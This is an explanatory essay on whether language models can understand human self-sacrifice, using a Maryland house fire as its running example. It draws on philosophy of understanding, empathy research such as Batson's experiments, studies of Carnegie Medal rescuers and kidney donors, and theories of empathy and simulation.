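# Can an AI System Understand Human Self-Sacrifice?

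## A parent in a burning building and the meanings of "understand"

Self-sacrifice means knowingly accepting a serious loss or risk to oneself for someone else's benefit. Whether an AI system can understand self-sacrifice is a fairly new question, but it revives an old dispute in philosophy and social science over whether an observer must share a person's motive to understand it. The AI systems discussed here are mainly language models, programs such as ChatGPT that developers train on enormous amounts of text and that answer questions in prose.

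The recurring example here is a parent who runs into a burning building to reach a child. On 5 July 2026, fire broke out in a two-story house in Hollywood, Maryland, and the father went back inside to look for his 10-year-old, according to ABC News' *Father dies after going back into burning home* (2026). Firefighters found him dead on the second floor, and officials later confirmed that the child had escaped safely. A language model can describe what this father did, and it could have predicted that many fathers would do the same. The question is whether it can also understand why he did it, or only has a record of what parents do.

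### Five things an observer can do with the act

The word "understand" has at least five meanings. An observer might predict the act, correctly saying what the parent will do, by whatever method. She might explain its causes, such as upbringing or evolution. She might comprehend it, which here means grasping what the parent is acting for and why it matters to them, well enough to say what would change the act. She might share the motive, meaning that the same concern moves her or could move her. Or she might endorse it, judging that the concern is a good reason to run into a fire. In conversation, people switch between these meanings without noticing, and "I completely understand" can mean almost any of them, so it helps to look at observers who understand in some of these senses but not others.

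An insurer could price a policy using only a table of rescue rates. The table might show, to use an invented figure, that parents go back in during 70 of every 100 house fires in which they think a child is still inside. The same method would work for a table of roof collapses. The German sociologist Max Weber, in *Definition of Sociology* (1994), a reprint of work from before his death in 1920, held that a regularity of this kind remains an "incomprehensible statistical probability", however exact the numbers, until someone connects it with what the people involved mean to do. He also held that a motive that makes perfect sense of an act is only a plausible hypothesis until there is evidence that people do act that way. Someone who wants to understand the parent can therefore use the insurer's table to check explanations that merely sound right.

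A biologist can explain that parents in general have such a disposition because those who protected their young left more surviving descendants. This may well be true, but the father need never have heard of it, and he did not climb the stairs for the sake of his descendants in general. Weber made the same point about research on social insects. He thought we can fairly easily see how a soldier termite's behavior helps the colony survive, but that this leaves open what leads the individual termite to behave that way.

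A friend who has no children, and has never felt what a parent feels for one, can still say that he went in for this child, that his own safety hardly mattered to him, and that he would have let the house and everything in it burn. She seems to understand the act without sharing the motive. Weber would have agreed, since he held that "one need not have been Caesar in order to understand Caesar". He believed that we can understand, to a significant degree, emotions stronger than any we are capable of, though he conceded that this gets harder the more a person's ultimate values differ from our own. But the friend has presumably loved somebody, and philosophers disagree about whether she could understand the act as well if she had never loved anyone.

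Another parent shares the motive and would feel the same urge to go in. She may still refuse to endorse what he did, perhaps because two younger children on the lawn needed a living father. She may also be bad at predicting it. She might not know whether she would have gone in herself, and an insurer with no insight into parents could give a better estimate.

### A record and a grasp

A mere record of a behavioral pattern stores a link from a situation to an act. For example, if a house is on fire and a child is inside, the parent goes in. Such a record could be very long and very accurate, with separate entries for fires of different sizes and children of different ages.

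A simpler case makes it easier to see what it would lack. In *Machine understanding* (2026), a review that draws on philosophy, psychology and computer science, Chen, Grimm and colleagues compare two imaginary programs that predict how far an object falls in a given time. LOOK-UP stores a table of observed distances. EQUATION computes the distance from the formula d = ½gt², where t is the time and g the acceleration due to gravity. On one test, LOOK-UP gets 83% of the answers right and EQUATION only 76%, because the observed distances reflect air resistance, which the formula ignores. But when a time is missing from the table, LOOK-UP fails and EQUATION succeeds. Someone who saw only the first test would wrongly conclude that LOOK-UP was the program with a grasp of falling objects.

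According to Chen and colleagues, the philosopher James Woodward ties this kind of grasp to the ability to answer questions of the form "what if things had been different?" The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Understanding* (2021) illustrates the idea with car mechanics, who can make sense of an engine they have never seen before and predict how changing one part will affect the others. We can ask the same kind of what-if question about the parent.

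Suppose the child were already outside. A record that links burning houses to parental rescues has no useful entry for this case. Someone who comprehends the act would ask what the parent believes, because a parent who can see the child on the lawn has no reason to go in, but one who thinks the child is upstairs has a strong reason to. The Maryland fire may have been such a case. The officials' statement leaves open whether the child was out before the father turned back. If the child was, a rule that parents stay out when the child is safe would have failed, but asking what the father believed would have given the right answer.

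Suppose instead that the child were a stranger's. Whether the parent would still go in depends on which concern moved them in the original case. A parent who acted out of concern for their own child in particular would have much less reason to go in, while one moved by concern for any child in danger would still go. Understanding the original act means knowing which concern it was, or at least recognizing that a single rescue does not show which.

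If the parent had set the fire, love might still explain why they ran into the house, but so might guilt or fear of prison. An observer who grasps this will think of further questions, such as whether the parent would hold back if a firefighter were already carrying the child down the stairs. A parent acting only for the child's safety would get out of the way.

Explanations can go into a record too. Anybody can memorize the sentence "He went in because he loved her." The philosopher Alison Hills, as reported in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, imagines someone who accepts on another person's word that it is right to give to charity because we owe help to the very needy, but who has only a dim sense of how the reason supports the conclusion. In her view, this person can't do anything with the connection, such as draw further inferences from it. A correct explanation of the rescue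 is therefore weak evidence of understanding, whether it comes from a schoolchild or a machine. Answers to follow-up questions are better evidence, provided the questions are new. Ned Block, another philosopher, suggested that a system relying on a series of look-up tables might mimic intelligence without having any, and a large enough table would also hold answers to all the usual follow-ups.

### How a language model learns to write about love

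Mathematically, a language model is a function. Queloz and Beckmann (2026) describe in *A Polyphonic Conception of AI Understanding* how the program converts the input text into numbers, passes them through layers of calculation, and returns a probability for each possible next token (a word or a piece of one). The calculation depends on a very large set of adjustable numbers, called weights, which start out random. In the Harvard Gazette's *Does AI understand?* (2025), the computer scientist Stratos Idreos explains that developers train the system by repeatedly feeding data through it, comparing the result with the right answer, and adjusting the weights until the system converges on the right output.

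A language model is trained to predict the next word in existing text. Given the words "She ran back into the burning house to find her", an untrained model might rate "daughter" and "umbrella" as about equally likely, while a trained one rates "daughter" far higher. The training text is essentially everything on the internet, along with countless digitized books, according to Science News' *Why large language models aren't headed toward humanlike understanding*. Developers then usually train the model further to give helpful answers rather than merely continue the text it receives.

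That text is full of parents who die for their children, in novels, news reports and eulogies, and of commentary on why people do such things. A model trained on it will write fluently, even movingly, about a parent's love whether or not it comprehends anything, because training rewards that kind of writing. We usually assume there is more than fluency behind a person's words. Cheryl Chen, who teaches philosophy at Harvard, points out in the Harvard Gazette that when someone remarks that it is raining, we assume they have felt rain on their skin. A language model's fluency doesn't justify that kind of assumption. Even its answers to the "what if" questions are somewhat weaker evidence of understanding, since people have also written stories about fathers who started the fire and children who turned out to be safe next door.

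The model may have more than a record. Training rewards certain outputs but leaves open what arrangement of weights will produce them, and one good way to predict what a character does next might be to keep track of what the character wants. Experiments on simpler subjects have had mixed results. Chen and colleagues describe a model that researchers trained on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello. The researchers could recover the rules and the state of the board from the model's internal activity. Keyon Vafa, a researcher at Harvard, and his colleagues trained a different model on street directions in Manhattan. It gave accurate directions 99% of the time, but when they pieced together the map that its answers implied, they found roads that do not exist and routes that jumped across Central Park. Neither experiment bears directly on what a large commercial model has learned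 about parents, but together they show that a model can predict very well with either an orderly picture of its subject or an incoherent one.

Early models like GPT-2 are a fairly clear case of fluency without much understanding. *What does it mean to understand language?* (2025) treats them as the best examples of systems that process language only shallowly, with remarkable command of linguistic patterns but little ability to use language to get things done. The computer scientist Melanie Mitchell considers "doing the right thing in a new situation" the core of understanding. She and Martha Lewis found a related weakness in somewhat later GPT models by giving them letter puzzles, first with the normal alphabet and then with a scrambled one. People did well on both, but the models did worse on the scrambled version. All of these systems are now old, so the results are weak evidence about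 current ones. Changing a familiar problem and checking whether a model can still solve it is still a good method.

People may not be so different from language models. *Reasoning as Pattern Matching* (2026) points to cases where people don't behave as they would if they reasoned from structured models of the world. Their lapses resemble those of language models. Someone who hears about the Maryland fire and says "well, he was a father" may be doing little more than completing a familiar pattern.

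### No agreed meaning

Researchers do not agree on what would count as understanding in a machine. "There's definitely no consensus," Vafa told the Harvard Gazette. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) describes the field as deeply divided, and *Understanding Large Language Models* (2026) attributes the disagreement partly to the lack of a rigorous definition of "understanding" that everyone accepts.

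Queloz and Beckmann distinguish people who apply "understanding" freely to language models, people who insist on statistical terms such as "pattern-matching", and people who think it doesn't matter whether the models understand so long as the outputs are good. They argue that the question comes back whichever vocabulary one picks. A doctor who gets an unusual diagnosis from a model has to decide whether to trust it. Calling the output pattern-matching does not help her, because she needs to know whether the patterns reflect the causes of the disease or only the usual wording of medical texts, and that is more or less the question of whether the model understands. The argument also applies to the fire, since a woman who asks a chatbot why her brother went back into the house needs to know what its answer is based on.

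Queloz and Beckmann warn against inferring one ability from another when testing whether a language model understands something. People who can explain something can usually also predict it and reason about changed cases, so one success is decent evidence of the others. But in a language model, separate mechanisms of uneven quality may produce these abilities, so a model that explains the rescue well could still be wrong about the child on the lawn.

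Chen and colleagues sort the rival accounts by what they take understanding to be. On one account, understanding depends on what is inside the system, so a researcher would look for an internal representation of the child's safety as the parent's goal. On another, it is an ability, so the researcher would test the system on new versions of the fire scenario. Either account can add a historical requirement that the system's grasp came from the right sort of contact with its subject. The worry behind this requirement is Stevan Harnad's symbol-grounding problem, which *Agentic Large Language Models* discusses. Harnad compares a system that defines words only through other words to a person trying to learn Chinese from a Chinese–Chinese dictionary. Defenders of language models reply that the people who wrote the training text had contact with real parents and children, and that the models are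 connected to the subject through those writers.

The remaining requirement is experience, and philosophers disagree on whether understanding needs consciousness. Stephen Turner gives the example of a mother who tells her 13-year-old daughter that she does not know what love is. The girl can use the word perfectly well but, according to Turner, lacks the experience bound up with it. Chen and colleagues mention a weaker reading, in which understanding love means having a working model of it, not feeling it, though feeling it might be the only way to build the model. If experience is just a means of building the model, it makes sense to ask whether a machine could build it another way, for instance from millions of written accounts.

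Two claims need testing. The first is that comprehending a motive requires sharing it, so nobody who could not be moved as the parent was can grasp why the parent went in. This applies to the childless friend as much as to any machine. The second is that current AI systems only record, storing links between situations, acts and the explanations people usually give. The two claims often appear together, but neither implies the other. If sharing is necessary and language models share nothing, then they do not comprehend the parent, but they might still be far more than records and correctly answer new questions about the fire. And if the friend is right that she understands, the models might still hold nothing but a very large table.

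## Why people risk their lives for others

Researchers cannot put people in mortal danger to see who tries to rescue them, so much of what they know about self-sacrifice comes from people who have already risked their lives. Some have received the Carnegie Medal, which the Carnegie Hero Fund Commission awards to civilians in the United States and Canada who take extraordinary risks to save someone. *Psychopathy to Altruism*, a review of research on selfish and selfless behavior, counts 94 recipients in 2016, of whom 12 died in the attempt. A car killed Kiera Larsen, who was 10, after she got a two-year-old out of its path.

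The Commission excludes anyone who was responsible for the victim's safety, so few medalists are parents who saved their own children. The medal records are therefore better evidence about people who help strangers than about the father in Maryland.

### What rescuers remember

Rand and Epstein (2014), in *Risking Your Life without a Second Thought*, asked whether rescuers act on impulse or must first overcome their fear through willpower. They searched the news for interviews with people who received the Carnegie Hero Medal between December 1998 and June 2012, and found 51 who described how they decided to act. Christine Marty, a college student who rescued a 69-year-old from a car in a flash flood, said she was thankful that she "was able to act and not think about it."

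Participants recruited online then rated the rescuers' statements on a scale from 1 (intuitive and fast) to 7 (reasoned and slow). The researchers mixed in statements by other people about a time when following their intuition or thinking carefully had worked out well. The rescuers' statements averaged 2.61, close to the 2.84 for the intuitive comparison statements and far from the 6.23 for the careful ones.

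To check whether the rescuers had no time to think, Rand and Epstein asked another 106 people to read descriptions of the emergencies and estimate how long each rescuer had before it was too late. In 36 of the 51 cases, the typical estimate was at least a minute. Rescuers who had more time did not sound noticeably more deliberate than those who had less.

This is good evidence of how rescuers talk, but weaker evidence of what they were thinking. Rand and Epstein acknowledge that memories of such an emotional event may be distorted, that some rescuers may have been more willing than others to give interviews, and that people may not describe their own thinking accurately. Modesty could also affect what rescuers say, since it's easier to tell a reporter "I didn't think about it" than "I considered the danger and decided that I was willing to die."

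The statements also reveal little about motive. Daryl Starnes, who at 70 climbed into a burning vehicle to reach a trapped woman, said he just did what he felt he needed to do. Even if this is true, it doesn't explain why he felt that way.

### Relatives first

Another approach is to look at whom people choose to help. Burnstein, Crandall and Kitayama (1994), in *Some neo-Darwinian decision rules for altruism*, gave participants hypothetical choices about whom to save from death, such as in a burning house, and whom to do everyday favors for. For the favors, participants often chose the sick over the healthy and the poor over the wealthy. When lives were at stake, they gave more weight to kinship, and they favored a woman who could still have children over one past menopause.

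What people say they would do in a fire may differ from what they would actually do, but behavior in real disasters also suggests that people help relatives first. Even emergency workers tend to go to their own relatives before they help the wider community.

Burnstein and colleagues were testing an idea from evolutionary biology called kin selection. A disposition to help relatives can spread even if it harms the helper, because relatives are likely to carry the same genes. Animal Behaviour Wiki's *Kin selection* (2021) gives the example of honey bees, whose sterile workers leave reproduction to their mother. The biologist W. D. Hamilton expressed the condition as a simple inequality, now known as Hamilton's rule:

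rB > C

Natural selection favors helping if rB is larger than C, where r is the relatedness between helper and recipient, B is the benefit to the recipient and C is the cost to the helper. Biologists measure both B and C in offspring gained or lost.

Suppose a child will certainly die in a fire unless a parent goes in. In this invented example, the parent has a 60% chance of saving the child and a 50% chance of dying. Their relatedness, r, is ½. If the child could expect to have two children one day, the expected benefit, B, is 0.6 × 2 = 1.2, and rB is 0.6. If the parent could expect to have one more child, the expected loss, C, is 0.5 × 1 = 0.5. Since rB is greater than C, selection favors going in. For a niece, r is only ¼, so rB falls to 0.3, which is less than C, and selection favors staying outside.

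The father's death would also affect the two younger children on the lawn. Suppose that they too could expect two children each, and that losing him would reduce this by a fifth, or 0.4 each. Weighted by a relatedness of ½, the loss totals 0.4. The father has a 50% chance of dying, so this adds 0.2 to the expected loss. That brings it to 0.7, and selection no longer favors going in.

For an unrelated child, r is close to zero, and the rule as applied here never favors a dangerous rescue, yet people attempt such rescues. *David Barash disses group selection as an explanation for altruism* (Why Evolution Is True, 2015) attributes this either to culture or to a "hijacking" of behavior that evolved to benefit kin. Skyrms (2002), however, explains that altruism can evolve when altruists tend to interact with one another, whatever brings them together, and that Hamilton himself regarded kinship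 as just one way for this to happen.

But we can't infer from any of this what the parent wants. Suppose the father had learned a week earlier that the hospital had switched two babies and that the child upstairs was not biologically his. Then r would be about zero, but hardly anyone would expect him to stop at the door. Adoptive parents love their children too. Evolution may well have led parents to care about the children they raise, and in that case the parent wants this child to live.

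### Concern for the child or relief for the parent

Even if the father was thinking only of the child, he may have wanted to save her for his own sake. The 18th-century writer Bernard Mandeville argued that there is no merit in saving a baby about to fall into a fire, because we do it to spare ourselves the pain of watching the baby fall.

The psychologist Daniel Batson spent years testing claims like this one. *Evidence for Altruism* (Batson and Shaw, 1991) defines an altruistic motive as one whose ultimate goal is to increase another person's welfare. "Ultimate" here means that the person wants it for its own sake. (Biologists use "ultimate" differently, for explanations of how a trait evolved.) Someone acting on an altruistic motive may feel wonderful afterward, as long as that feeling was not the goal.

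On this definition, dying for someone does not prove that a person's motive was altruistic. Batson and Shaw point out that a soldier who throws himself on a grenade might want admiration or a reward in the afterlife, or might dread the guilt of letting his comrades die. He might also have misjudged the danger. A single act usually fits several motives, so they recommend changing the situation so that the person can get one of the things he might want without the other.

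Mandeville claimed that people help others to relieve their own distress at seeing them suffer. A person with only that motive could either help or leave, but leaving does nothing for the sufferer.

In a typical experiment, participants watch someone who seems to be reacting badly to a series of electric shocks. The researchers measure how much empathy each participant feels, or influence it, for instance by asking some of them to imagine how the other person feels. By "empathy" Batson means warm feelings such as sympathy and tenderness. The researchers then tell some participants that they will have to keep watching if they don't help, and others that they won't see any more of it. Finally, they offer everyone the chance to take the shocks in the other person's place. The two theories agree about people who feel little empathy and disagree about people who feel a lot:

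| | Leaving is easy | Leaving is difficult |
|---|---|---|
| Little empathy, both theories | Few help | Many help |
| Much empathy, if they want relief for themselves | Few help | Many help |
| Much empathy, if they care about the victim | Many help | Many help |

By 1991, researchers had run more than half a dozen experiments of this kind. According to Batson and Shaw, people who felt a lot of empathy consistently helped even when they could easily leave. Being able to leave easily reduced helping only among people who felt mainly anxious or upset themselves.

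A person can leave the room and still feel guilty, so Batson's group also tested whether people help just to avoid guilt. Participants could take the shocks only if they first passed a qualifying test, and the researchers told some that most students pass and others that most fail. If most people fail, there is no shame in failing, so someone who only wants a clear conscience can volunteer and then not try hard. Participants with little empathy scored worse when they thought the test was difficult than when they thought it was easy, while those with a lot of empathy scored better.

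Another possibility is that people help to feel proud of themselves. In another experiment, participants expected to be able to spare someone a series of shocks, but half of them then learned that they would not get the chance. Some also learned that the person would no longer receive any shocks. Among participants who felt a lot of empathy, mood improved more when the other person was safe, whether or not they had helped. This suggests that they cared about the person's safety more than about being the one to help. Similarly, a parent who sees a firefighter already carrying their child down the stairs would be disappointed only if they had wanted to be a hero.

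*Empathic joy and the empathy-altruism hypothesis* reports results that do not fit a subtler theory, that people help because they look forward to sharing the victim's joy. If the theory were right, people would be more eager to hear from a person in need again when that person was more likely to be doing better. Participants learned that the chance of improvement was 20%, 50% or 80%, then chose whether to hear an update. Those with a lot of empathy were more likely to want the update, but better odds of good news did not steadily increase their interest.

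### Cialdini's challenge

The psychologist Robert Cialdini and his colleagues argued instead that feeling empathy for someone who suffers makes people sad, and that they help because helping cheers them up. Anything else that cheered them up would work just as well, so if they expect something pleasant to happen whether or not they help, empathy should no longer make them more likely to help.

Mark Schaller and Cialdini ran this test in 1988 and claimed support for their theory, though they admitted that the evidence was weak. The amount of help people offered favored their theory, but the result was statistically reliable only in an after-the-fact analysis that accounted for the time of semester. The proportion of people who helped fit Batson's theory at least as well as theirs. Batson's group then ran two experiments with a similar design, and both supported his theory.

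This account of the dispute comes from Batson and Shaw, who were hardly neutral, although they add that they "may be the ones who are wrong." Their opponents, Cialdini and his colleagues, later conceded in *Reinterpreting the empathy altruism relationship* that Batson's position appeared to have "won the war in important respects" against explanations based on selfish motives.

Cialdini's group then raised a different objection. Altruism, as Batson defines it, requires two separate people, one who helps and one who benefits. The group suggested that when we take another person's perspective, we start to see part of ourselves in them, so helping them is partly helping ourselves. A later paper by Maner, Luce, Cialdini and colleagues, *The effects of perspective taking on motivations for helping: Still no evidence for altruism*, measured several motives other than altruism and controlled for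 them when examining the link between empathy and helping.

The objection seems especially strong for parents, who often say that a child is part of them. But the father who goes back into the house knows that his child's survival is different from his own. If he goes in knowing that he may die and she may live, he is choosing between two outcomes that are very different for him. We can say that his "self" includes the child, but then acting for himself includes dying so that she can live, which most people would call selfless.

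Batson's experiments are fairly strong evidence against the simpler selfish explanations, at least for the people and situations he studied, often students deciding whether to take unpleasant shocks for a stranger. Batson and Shaw treat a parent's attachment to a child as the model case of a bond that strengthens empathy, so their theory predicts a powerful altruistic motive in the burning house, though nobody has tested that prediction in a fire. Batson also accepts that concern for others might not always come from empathy. In a discussion hosted by the National Humanities Center (2009), he wrote that his hypothesis "makes no claim about being the only source of altruistic motivation."

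### People who give a kidney to a stranger

Some people take time to decide on a serious sacrifice. Roughly 4,000 people in the United States gave a kidney to a stranger between 2001 and 2022, according to *Choosing Not to Eat Meat*, a study that compares vegetarian children with extraordinary altruists. These donors have an operation they do not need for someone they will probably never meet. Social pressure to donate is presumably weak, since hardly anyone does it.

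The psychologist Abigail Marsh and her colleagues have studied these donors for years. They found that donors tend to have a larger right amygdala, a brain region involved in responding to fear, and that it reacts more strongly when they see frightened faces. *Increased similarity of neural responses to experienced and empathic distress* compared 29 donors with 28 other people. The donors' brain responses to another person's distress more closely resembled their responses to their own.

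Amormino, Ploe and Marsh (2022), in *Moral foundations, values, and judgments in extraordinary altruists*, gave questionnaires to 61 donors and 58 comparable people. They expected the two groups to differ in their basic values, but found no difference. Harm to others was the only moral concern they measured that donors cared about more than the comparison group did.

These findings suggest that donors have an unusually strong form of a concern most people share. But a brain scan cannot show a person's motive. Someone who responds strongly to frightened faces might act to relieve their own discomfort or to help the other person. Donors themselves give many different reasons, from religious faith to the view that we should do as much good as we can.

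Marsh's group has also looked for traits that donors share with other extraordinary altruists. *Unselfish traits and social decision-making patterns characterize six populations* covers 347 such people, including 27 rescuers who had received the Carnegie Medal. The group concluded that unselfishness is typical of these populations, although the sample included too few rescuers to settle much about them.

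### Reflex or reason

If many rescuers act before they deliberate, they may have no motive for an observer to understand. Batson and Shaw say that an act someone performs automatically, without any goal, is neither altruistic nor egoistic, however much good it does. If running into a fire is as automatic as blinking, a biologist can explain it and an insurer can predict it, but there is no purpose behind it to understand. A language model that had only a record of what parents do would then not be missing anything.

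Some rescues may also fall outside the definition of self-sacrifice, which requires that a person knowingly accept the risk. But people can know about a risk without thinking about it at the time. Christine Marty presumably knew that floodwater is dangerous, even if she was not thinking about the danger when she reached the car.

The other answer is that a fast act can still have a goal. A driver brakes for a pedestrian before she has had time to think, but she does it to avoid hitting him. Rand and Epstein told their raters that intuitive decisions are fast, automatic, emotional and effortless, but a decision with all of these traits can still have a goal.

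According to Batson and Shaw, we can tell that someone has a goal if they look for another route when the first is blocked and stop once the goal is reached. Rescuers appear to behave this way. Louis Scharold, a 72-year-old medalist, reached through the broken windshield of a burning truck to pull out the driver. A reflex would not have led him to the windshield, and he would have had no reason to reach in if the driver had already been standing on the road.

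Kermit Kubitz, another medalist, saw a man stab a 15-year-old girl in a bakery. He went for the attacker, who stabbed him too. Kubitz later called it "just instinct", but he also remembered thinking that he had to get the man out the door and that the man could kill him. He then said he would do this for another person's daughter because that person would do it for his, which is close to a reason. He may have come up with it afterward, and Batson and Shaw warn that people can be wrong about their own motives. His attempt to get the man out the door is better evidence of his goal.

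People can also prepare a fast reaction long in advance. *Situational awareness and situational heroism* examines the testimony of two men who confronted the attacker near London Bridge in 2019. One of them, Frost, said that while growing up in South Africa he had trained himself to override his fear when someone else was in need. He may have had no time to reason during the attack, but he had already spent years acting on the same reason, that someone else needed help.

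Rand and Epstein suggest that people get used to helping because helping friends and colleagues usually benefits them in the long run, and that they then carry on helping in emergencies where it could kill them. Marsh's group doubts that acts as rare as these reflect learned behavior. This is again a dispute about where the disposition comes from, and a habit that began because it benefited the rescuer can still be a habit of caring what happens to other people.

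The second answer fits the evidence better. Kidney donors don't act on reflex, and most of the rescuers described here adjusted what they did to what the victim needed. If so, understanding even a very fast rescue means knowing what the rescuer was trying to do and what would have made them stop. The rescuer may not be able to explain this, so an observer who relied only on interviews would mostly hear that people didn't think before acting.

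## Whether understanding a motive requires feeling it

An observer who cannot learn the motive from what the rescuer says might imagine being in the rescuer's place. She can picture the smoke and the child upstairs, and notice what she begins to feel. Many philosophers have thought that we understand other people in roughly this way, and some have argued that no other method gives the same understanding. If they are right, a being that can't feel anything, even in imagination, cannot fully understand the motive of the father in Maryland.

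The argument has three steps:

1. Emotions present their objects as mattering. A frightened person sees a fire as dangerous, and a parent who is terrified for a child sees the child's life as more important than anything else in the house.
2. To comprehend a motive is to grasp how its object mattered to the agent.
3. Only someone who can feel the emotion, at least in imagination, can grasp how the object mattered.

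On one view, anyone who can't feel an emotion, even in imagination, does not understand a motive that depends on it. A friend who would never run into a fire herself could still understand a father who did, as long as she can imagine his terror and feel a little of it. Psychologists call this sharing of feeling affective empathy and contrast it with cognitive empathy, which means working out what another person feels or thinks.

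The argument's first two steps fit a terrified parent better than a calm one. Someone who gives a kidney to a stranger may feel nothing unusual on the morning of the operation, although the stranger's health clearly matters to her. A defender could reply that caring about someone is an emotional attitude even when it produces no noticeable feeling. But if so, an observer might also be able to understand it without noticeable feeling. Most of the dispute is about the third step.

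### From sympathy to simulation

The idea is older than the word "empathy", which the psychologist Edward Titchener introduced into English in 1909 to translate the German *Einfühlung* ("feeling into"). The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Empathy* points to the 18th-century philosopher David Hume's remark that "the minds of men are mirrors to one another" as the core of the idea. Hume thought that we first form an idea of a person's feeling from its outward signs, such as their face or voice, and that this idea then becomes so vivid that it turns into the feeling itself.

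On this account, the observer has some idea of what the other person feels before sharing the feeling, which seems to count against the third step. But Hume also held that we copy our ideas from our own earlier experiences. He thought that a selfish person can't easily conceive of great friendship or generosity.

Adam Smith gave imagination a larger role than his friend Hume did. Olivia Bailey, in *Empathy, sensibility, and the novelist’s imagination*, quotes his example of consoling a man whose only son has died. Smith, who had no children, considers what he would suffer "if I was really you", rather than what he would suffer if he had a son and lost him. In doing so, he says, he changes "persons and characters" with the other man. He also thought a man could sympathize with a woman in childbirth, though he could never expect to suffer her pains himself.

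The German philosopher Theodor Lipps, who turned *Einfühlung* into a theory of how we know other minds, believed that when we see an angry face, we instinctively tend to imitate it. We don't notice this tendency, so we simply see the anger in the face. The usual alternative at the time was an inference from analogy: I shout when I am angry, he is shouting, so he is probably angry. Both accounts start from the observer's own feelings, so neither would help a being without feelings know other minds.

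Wilhelm Dilthey, another German philosopher, used a similar idea to separate the human sciences from the natural sciences. We explain a roof collapse by finding the laws behind it, but we understand people by working back from their words, gestures and deeds to the experience behind them. He called this *Verstehen* ("understanding"), a term Weber later adopted in sociology. In its fullest form, it means reliving the other person's experience. Dilthey thought reading could make this possible. He wrote that few people of his time could have had Martin Luther's religious experiences themselves, but they could relive them through Luther's letters.

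In *The Idea of History* (1946), the British philosopher R. G. Collingwood argued that historians must re-enact past thoughts in their own minds. To understand why an emperor issued an edict, a historian has to consider the situation as the emperor saw it, go through the options, and see the reasons for choosing the edict. She could do the same for the father. But Collingwood limited re-enactment to thought, because he did not believe that anyone could re-enact another person's feelings. His historian could follow the father's reasoning as he climbed the stairs without reproducing his terror. Collingwood therefore gives little support to the claim that an observer must feel what the agent felt, though people sometimes cite him in favor of empathy.

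In 1986, Robert Gordon and Jane Heal separately revived the idea as a theory of how people ordinarily understand each other, now known as simulation theory. In the version Alvin Goldman later developed, an observer who wants to know what the father will do starts by pretending to have his beliefs and desires. She runs her own decision-making process on them "offline", without setting off for the stairs herself, and attributes the resulting decision to him. Gordon thought she didn't need to examine her own state and transfer it to the father, because she can imagine the world from his position and decide what to do. Heal was mainly interested in how we understand other people's thinking. We work out what somebody will conclude about a problem by thinking about the same problem, just as anyone who can add can predict what another person will say 17 plus 26 is.

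According to the main rival view, called "theory-theory", people learn a theory of how minds work, much as they learn how objects behave. One generalization in that theory might be that people usually do what they believe will get them what they want, unless they want something else more. The friend only has to add that this father wanted his child to live more than he wanted to be safe, and that he thought the child was upstairs.

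Stephen Stich and Shaun Nichols, two defenders of theory-theory, argued against simulation by pointing to mistakes people make when predicting others' behavior. People who choose their own lottery ticket tend to demand more money for it than people who are given one, and observers often fail to predict this. If observers were simulating the situation in their own minds, they should get it right, because their minds have the same quirk. Simulation theorists reply that an observer may have imagined the situation badly. They add that a usable theory of human behavior would have to be implausibly large, whereas an observer who simulates can use the mind she already has.

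Many researchers now think that people understand each other partly by simulating each other's thoughts and feelings and partly by applying a theory of how minds work. But even if simulation theory is entirely right about humans, a different kind of mind might reach the same answers by using a theory. A language model has certainly been trained on enough text to learn one.

### What Bailey thinks only empathy can give

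Bailey argues, more specifically, that empathy gives us what she calls "humane understanding", and that we can't get it any other way.

She starts with emotions we have ourselves. A woman who is angry at a friend for betraying her sees the betrayal as calling for anger. She may decide on reflection that she is overreacting. But she can't be angry about the betrayal and also see nothing in it to be angry about.

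For Bailey, empathy means imagining another person's perspective with feeling, and she holds that the feelings are genuine. Someone who empathizes with the father is therefore afraid for the child, and this fear necessarily lets them see how the danger seemed to call for fear. They directly apprehend that his emotion made sense, given how things looked to him. They don't have to conclude that he was right to go in, or even that so much fear was appropriate.

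Bailey distinguishes this kind of understanding from two similar kinds. One comes from a narrative, such as the story of what happened to the father that night and in the years before. The other comes from taking someone's perspective without emotion, as a chess player might do with an opponent. An observer could learn from either that the father was afraid and why, but she would not see for herself how the situation called for fear. In the same way, a person can learn from an explanation why a joke is funny, and even predict which audiences will laugh, without finding it funny.

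The argument about anger shows that feeling an emotion is enough for this kind of understanding. To show that the feeling is also necessary, Bailey has to claim that only an emotion can present a situation as calling for that emotion. This is plausible if seeing the situation "directly" just means seeing it through the feeling. But then her thesis is nearly true by definition, and how much it matters depends on what else an observer without the feeling would get wrong.

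The philosopher Peter Goldie doubted that we can really take on another person's character in imagination. Bailey explains the objection with the example of a timid person, to whom even a bouncing puppy looks frightening. He doesn't think, "I am timid, so I will back away." A bold observer has to keep reminding herself that he is timid and asking what a timid person would do, which is nothing like how he sees the puppy. A timid observer would have the same trouble with Louis Scharold, who presumably didn't think about his own courage before he reached into the burning truck.

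Bailey tentatively replies that most of us have more than one way of feeling. We might have a "home" sensibility but slip into others, as we do when our mood changes, so an optimist could use her own streak of melancholy to empathize with a gloomy friend. Bailey admits that we may be unable to switch at will, and that very monstrous or very saintly outlooks may be out of reach for most of us. Many people would call it saintly to die for a stranger's child. If so, most people have no humane understanding of someone who does, and lacking it would not set a machine apart from them.

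Max Scheler, a German philosopher who criticized theories like Lipps's in the early 20th century, thought that understanding a feeling was separate from reproducing it. He argued that we can understand a drowning man's terror without feeling even a faint terror ourselves. A cruel person has to understand that his victim is suffering, since he enjoys that suffering. People can also catch a feeling without understanding anyone. A newborn may cry because another newborn is crying, but as the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy notes, it can't properly tell itself apart from the other baby.

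Even an adult who can tell her own feelings from another person's can feel the same emotion as that person but about something different. A mother who reads about the Maryland fire may burst into tears because she is picturing her own son in the bedroom. On the encyclopedia's account, her feeling counts as empathy with the father only if it is about his child, as his was.

A kidnapper who demands a ransom understands very well how much the child matters to the parents. He knows what they will give up, what would make them call the police, and that a photograph of the child will make them pay faster. He may feel none of their fear, but by the definition used so far, he understands their motive.

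But the third step only requires that an observer *can* feel the emotion. The kidnapper may have children of his own, and probably knows what fear is. Scheler's example of the drowning man has the same weakness, because everyone who understands the man's terror has been afraid of something. People who can't feel the emotion at all are a better test.

### Love before and after having a child

The philosopher L. A. Paul's idea of a transformative experience gives a reason to think that even the friend's imagination falls short. The psychologist M. J. Crockett, who has worked with Paul, explains the idea in the Mind & Life Podcast's *Changing the World is a Group Project* (2025). A transformative experience teaches people something they could not have learned without having it, and it also changes what they value. Tasting a durian, a tropical fruit known for its strange flavor, does the first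 in a small way but rarely does the second. Having a child often does both. Parents say that things they never cared about now seem important, and that things they used to care about no longer do.

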